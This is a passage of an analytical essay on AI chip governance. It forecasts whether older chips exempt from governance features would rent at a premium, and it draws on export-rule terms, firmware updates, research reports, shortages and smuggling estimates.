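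Old chips would rent at a discount only if customers rejected them very widely. Under the doubling assumption, old chips supply about 20% of computing power after two years. If customers with 20% of the demand still accept them, every old chip can be rented at the normal price. The share needed falls to 9% after three years. A law that forbids certain uses is therefore more likely to produce a lasting discount than the preferences of some customers. If large customers demanded governance features and old chips still rented for as much as new ones for the same work, that would be evidence against using the ivory case to predict chip prices.

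Old chips can sell at a premium in some markets and not in others at the same time. Spares for one model might be expensive while most old chips rent at a discount, or a premium might exist in one country but not in another.

### How the terms of the rule would change the forecast

A long notice period matters more for chips than it did for rifles. Chips from before May 2025, when the notice period began, would make up less than a tenth of the exempt computing power by the end of 2027. The rest would come mostly from ordinary growth. Each further year of notice would multiply the exempt stock by about 2.6.

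A larger stock doesn't necessarily delay a premium. If the objecting buyers' needs grow with the market, those needs outgrow a large stock as quickly as a small one, but if their needs are fixed, a stock 2.6 times as large would last almost ten years longer. In either case, speculators could add little to production, because factories are already close to their limits. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that customers had booked all the GPU capacity due to come online before August or September. A rush would therefore mostly change who owned the chips and what they paid.

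Under the June wording of the Chip Security Act, an old chip would lose its exemption when it left the United States. If the US share is still 72%, owners elsewhere would have only 28% of the exempt stock. If nearly all the buyers who object to governance features are abroad, they would run short more than a year earlier than if they could buy American chips, assuming 2.6-fold annual growth. The extra value would appear mainly in rents, because a sale abroad would also end the exemption.

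Even if serial numbers reliably prove a chip's age, a buyer who wants to escape governance features doesn't need an old chip if someone can disable the features on a new one. If disabling them costs $1,000 per chip, including the risk of punishment, few buyers will pay a premium above $1,000 for an old chip. Good records would then support a larger premium only among buyers who want to avoid the features legally.

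**Firmware updates.** An update that adds the required features to old chips could eliminate the exempt stock. A legislature could make the update compulsory, or a manufacturer could require it before providing repairs, security fixes or new software. An owner who refused would keep an ungoverned chip, but it would become outdated even faster. If the update were optional, owners could wait to see which kind of chip was worth more. The premium for ungoverned chips could not fall much below zero, because owners would install the update as soon as governed chips earned more.

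### What governance researchers say about existing chips

Researchers mostly see old chips as an enforcement gap and write little about their price. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions needed for governance. It suggested starting with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. Later chips would show signs of tampering, and eventually they would resist it.

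CNAS also warned that makers of current commercial chips don't usually design their security to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might remove a firmware licence, so an update could make an old chip formally compliant without making it reliable. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

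*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post about the timing of governance features, describes several ways to deal with what it calls legacy chips.

| Option | Assessment in the post |
|---|---|
| Update the firmware | Possible within months, but with weak security |
| Fit new security hardware to old servers | Two to four years if installation goes smoothly, and easier to tamper with than built-in features |
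| Replace the chips in major data centres | Three to five years |
| Scrap all old chips | Very expensive |
| Stop developing chips without the features and wait | Cheapest, but very slow |

The estimate for replacing chips looks cautious compared with current production. Computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year, so manufacturers take about nine months to add as much as already exists. But buyers want nearly all of that for expansion, so replacing old chips on schedule would mean giving up some growth. Waiting also reduces the old chips' share of computing power faster than "very slow" suggests, but most of them would keep running for years.

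The post gives about a 50% chance that the United States will enact location checks for exported chips before 2028, and about a 25% chance that the European Union will require some hardware feature before 2029. Its author says these estimates rest largely on intuition. Both forecasts could come true through minimal requirements that a firmware update might meet, in which case old chips would face little disadvantage.

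The flexHEG memo is much more ambitious. It lists what governments could enforce, such as a limit on the size of training runs, if all high-performance accelerators had a secure processor that checked each computation. That condition would not hold if millions of chips were exempt. The memo expresses hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A team demonstrated an early one in November 2024, but Forecasting AI Futures found no active flexHEG projects when it reviewed the field. Delays in this hardware increase the stock of chips without it.

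### Better algorithms

Old chips can do more each year as programmers find more efficient methods. If better algorithms each year halve the computing that a task needs, 1,250 chips can do after three years what once took 10,000. New chips benefit just as much, so this doesn't make old chips more valuable relative to new ones. A buyer with a fixed task needs fewer ungoverned chips, which makes a premium less likely. A buyer who wants to keep up with the leading AI companies gains nothing, because those companies use the same methods on far more hardware.

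How well old chips compare with new ones also depends on the task. The think tank IFP estimates that, in a like-for-like comparison, Nvidia's H200 roughly matches the newer Blackwell chips on many inference tasks. Blackwell has about a 1.5-fold advantage in training and up to a fivefold advantage in the inference tasks that suit it best. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because new chips had also improved in other ways. If both rates continued, old chips would supply about 4% of raw computing power after three years but less than 1% of the capacity for agents.

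### A general shortage

Rents in 2026 show that old chips can become more expensive without any governance rule. Demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If a rule took effect during such a shortage, people might attribute a large premium on old chips to the rule when it was actually caused by buyers' urgent need for any chip.

Comparing the prices of an old model and a new one wouldn't solve this, because the gap between them also changes for other reasons. In November 2025 a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more to rent than an H200. The investor Tunguz reports that the gap later widened to $1.80, after new AI models increased demand for newer chips. A researcher who used this gap to measure the premium would have found a change of $1.52 an hour with no rule in force. Comparing two chips that are identical except for the governance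 features would be much cleaner.

A shortage can also make a real premium larger. If governed chips have a year-long waiting list, a buyer who objects to them has fewer alternatives and may bid more for an old chip. But a shortage attracts investment in new chips, and when those arrive, the prices of both governed and old chips should fall.

### Buyers who need only a few chips

Even a small share of the exempt stock may be enough for someone who wants to evade the rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide, but about a third of China's total.

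The exempt stock could be much larger than that. If it reached 135 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about 98 million would still be running three years later. They would supply only 4% of the world's computing power by then, but that would still be more than fifty times the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

A buyer who needed 100,000 ungoverned chips would want about one in a thousand, far too few to raise the price. A premium near zero would therefore mean that such a buyer could get them cheaply. The price wouldn't show whether the rule is working, so policymakers would have to look at who holds the old chips and what they run on them.
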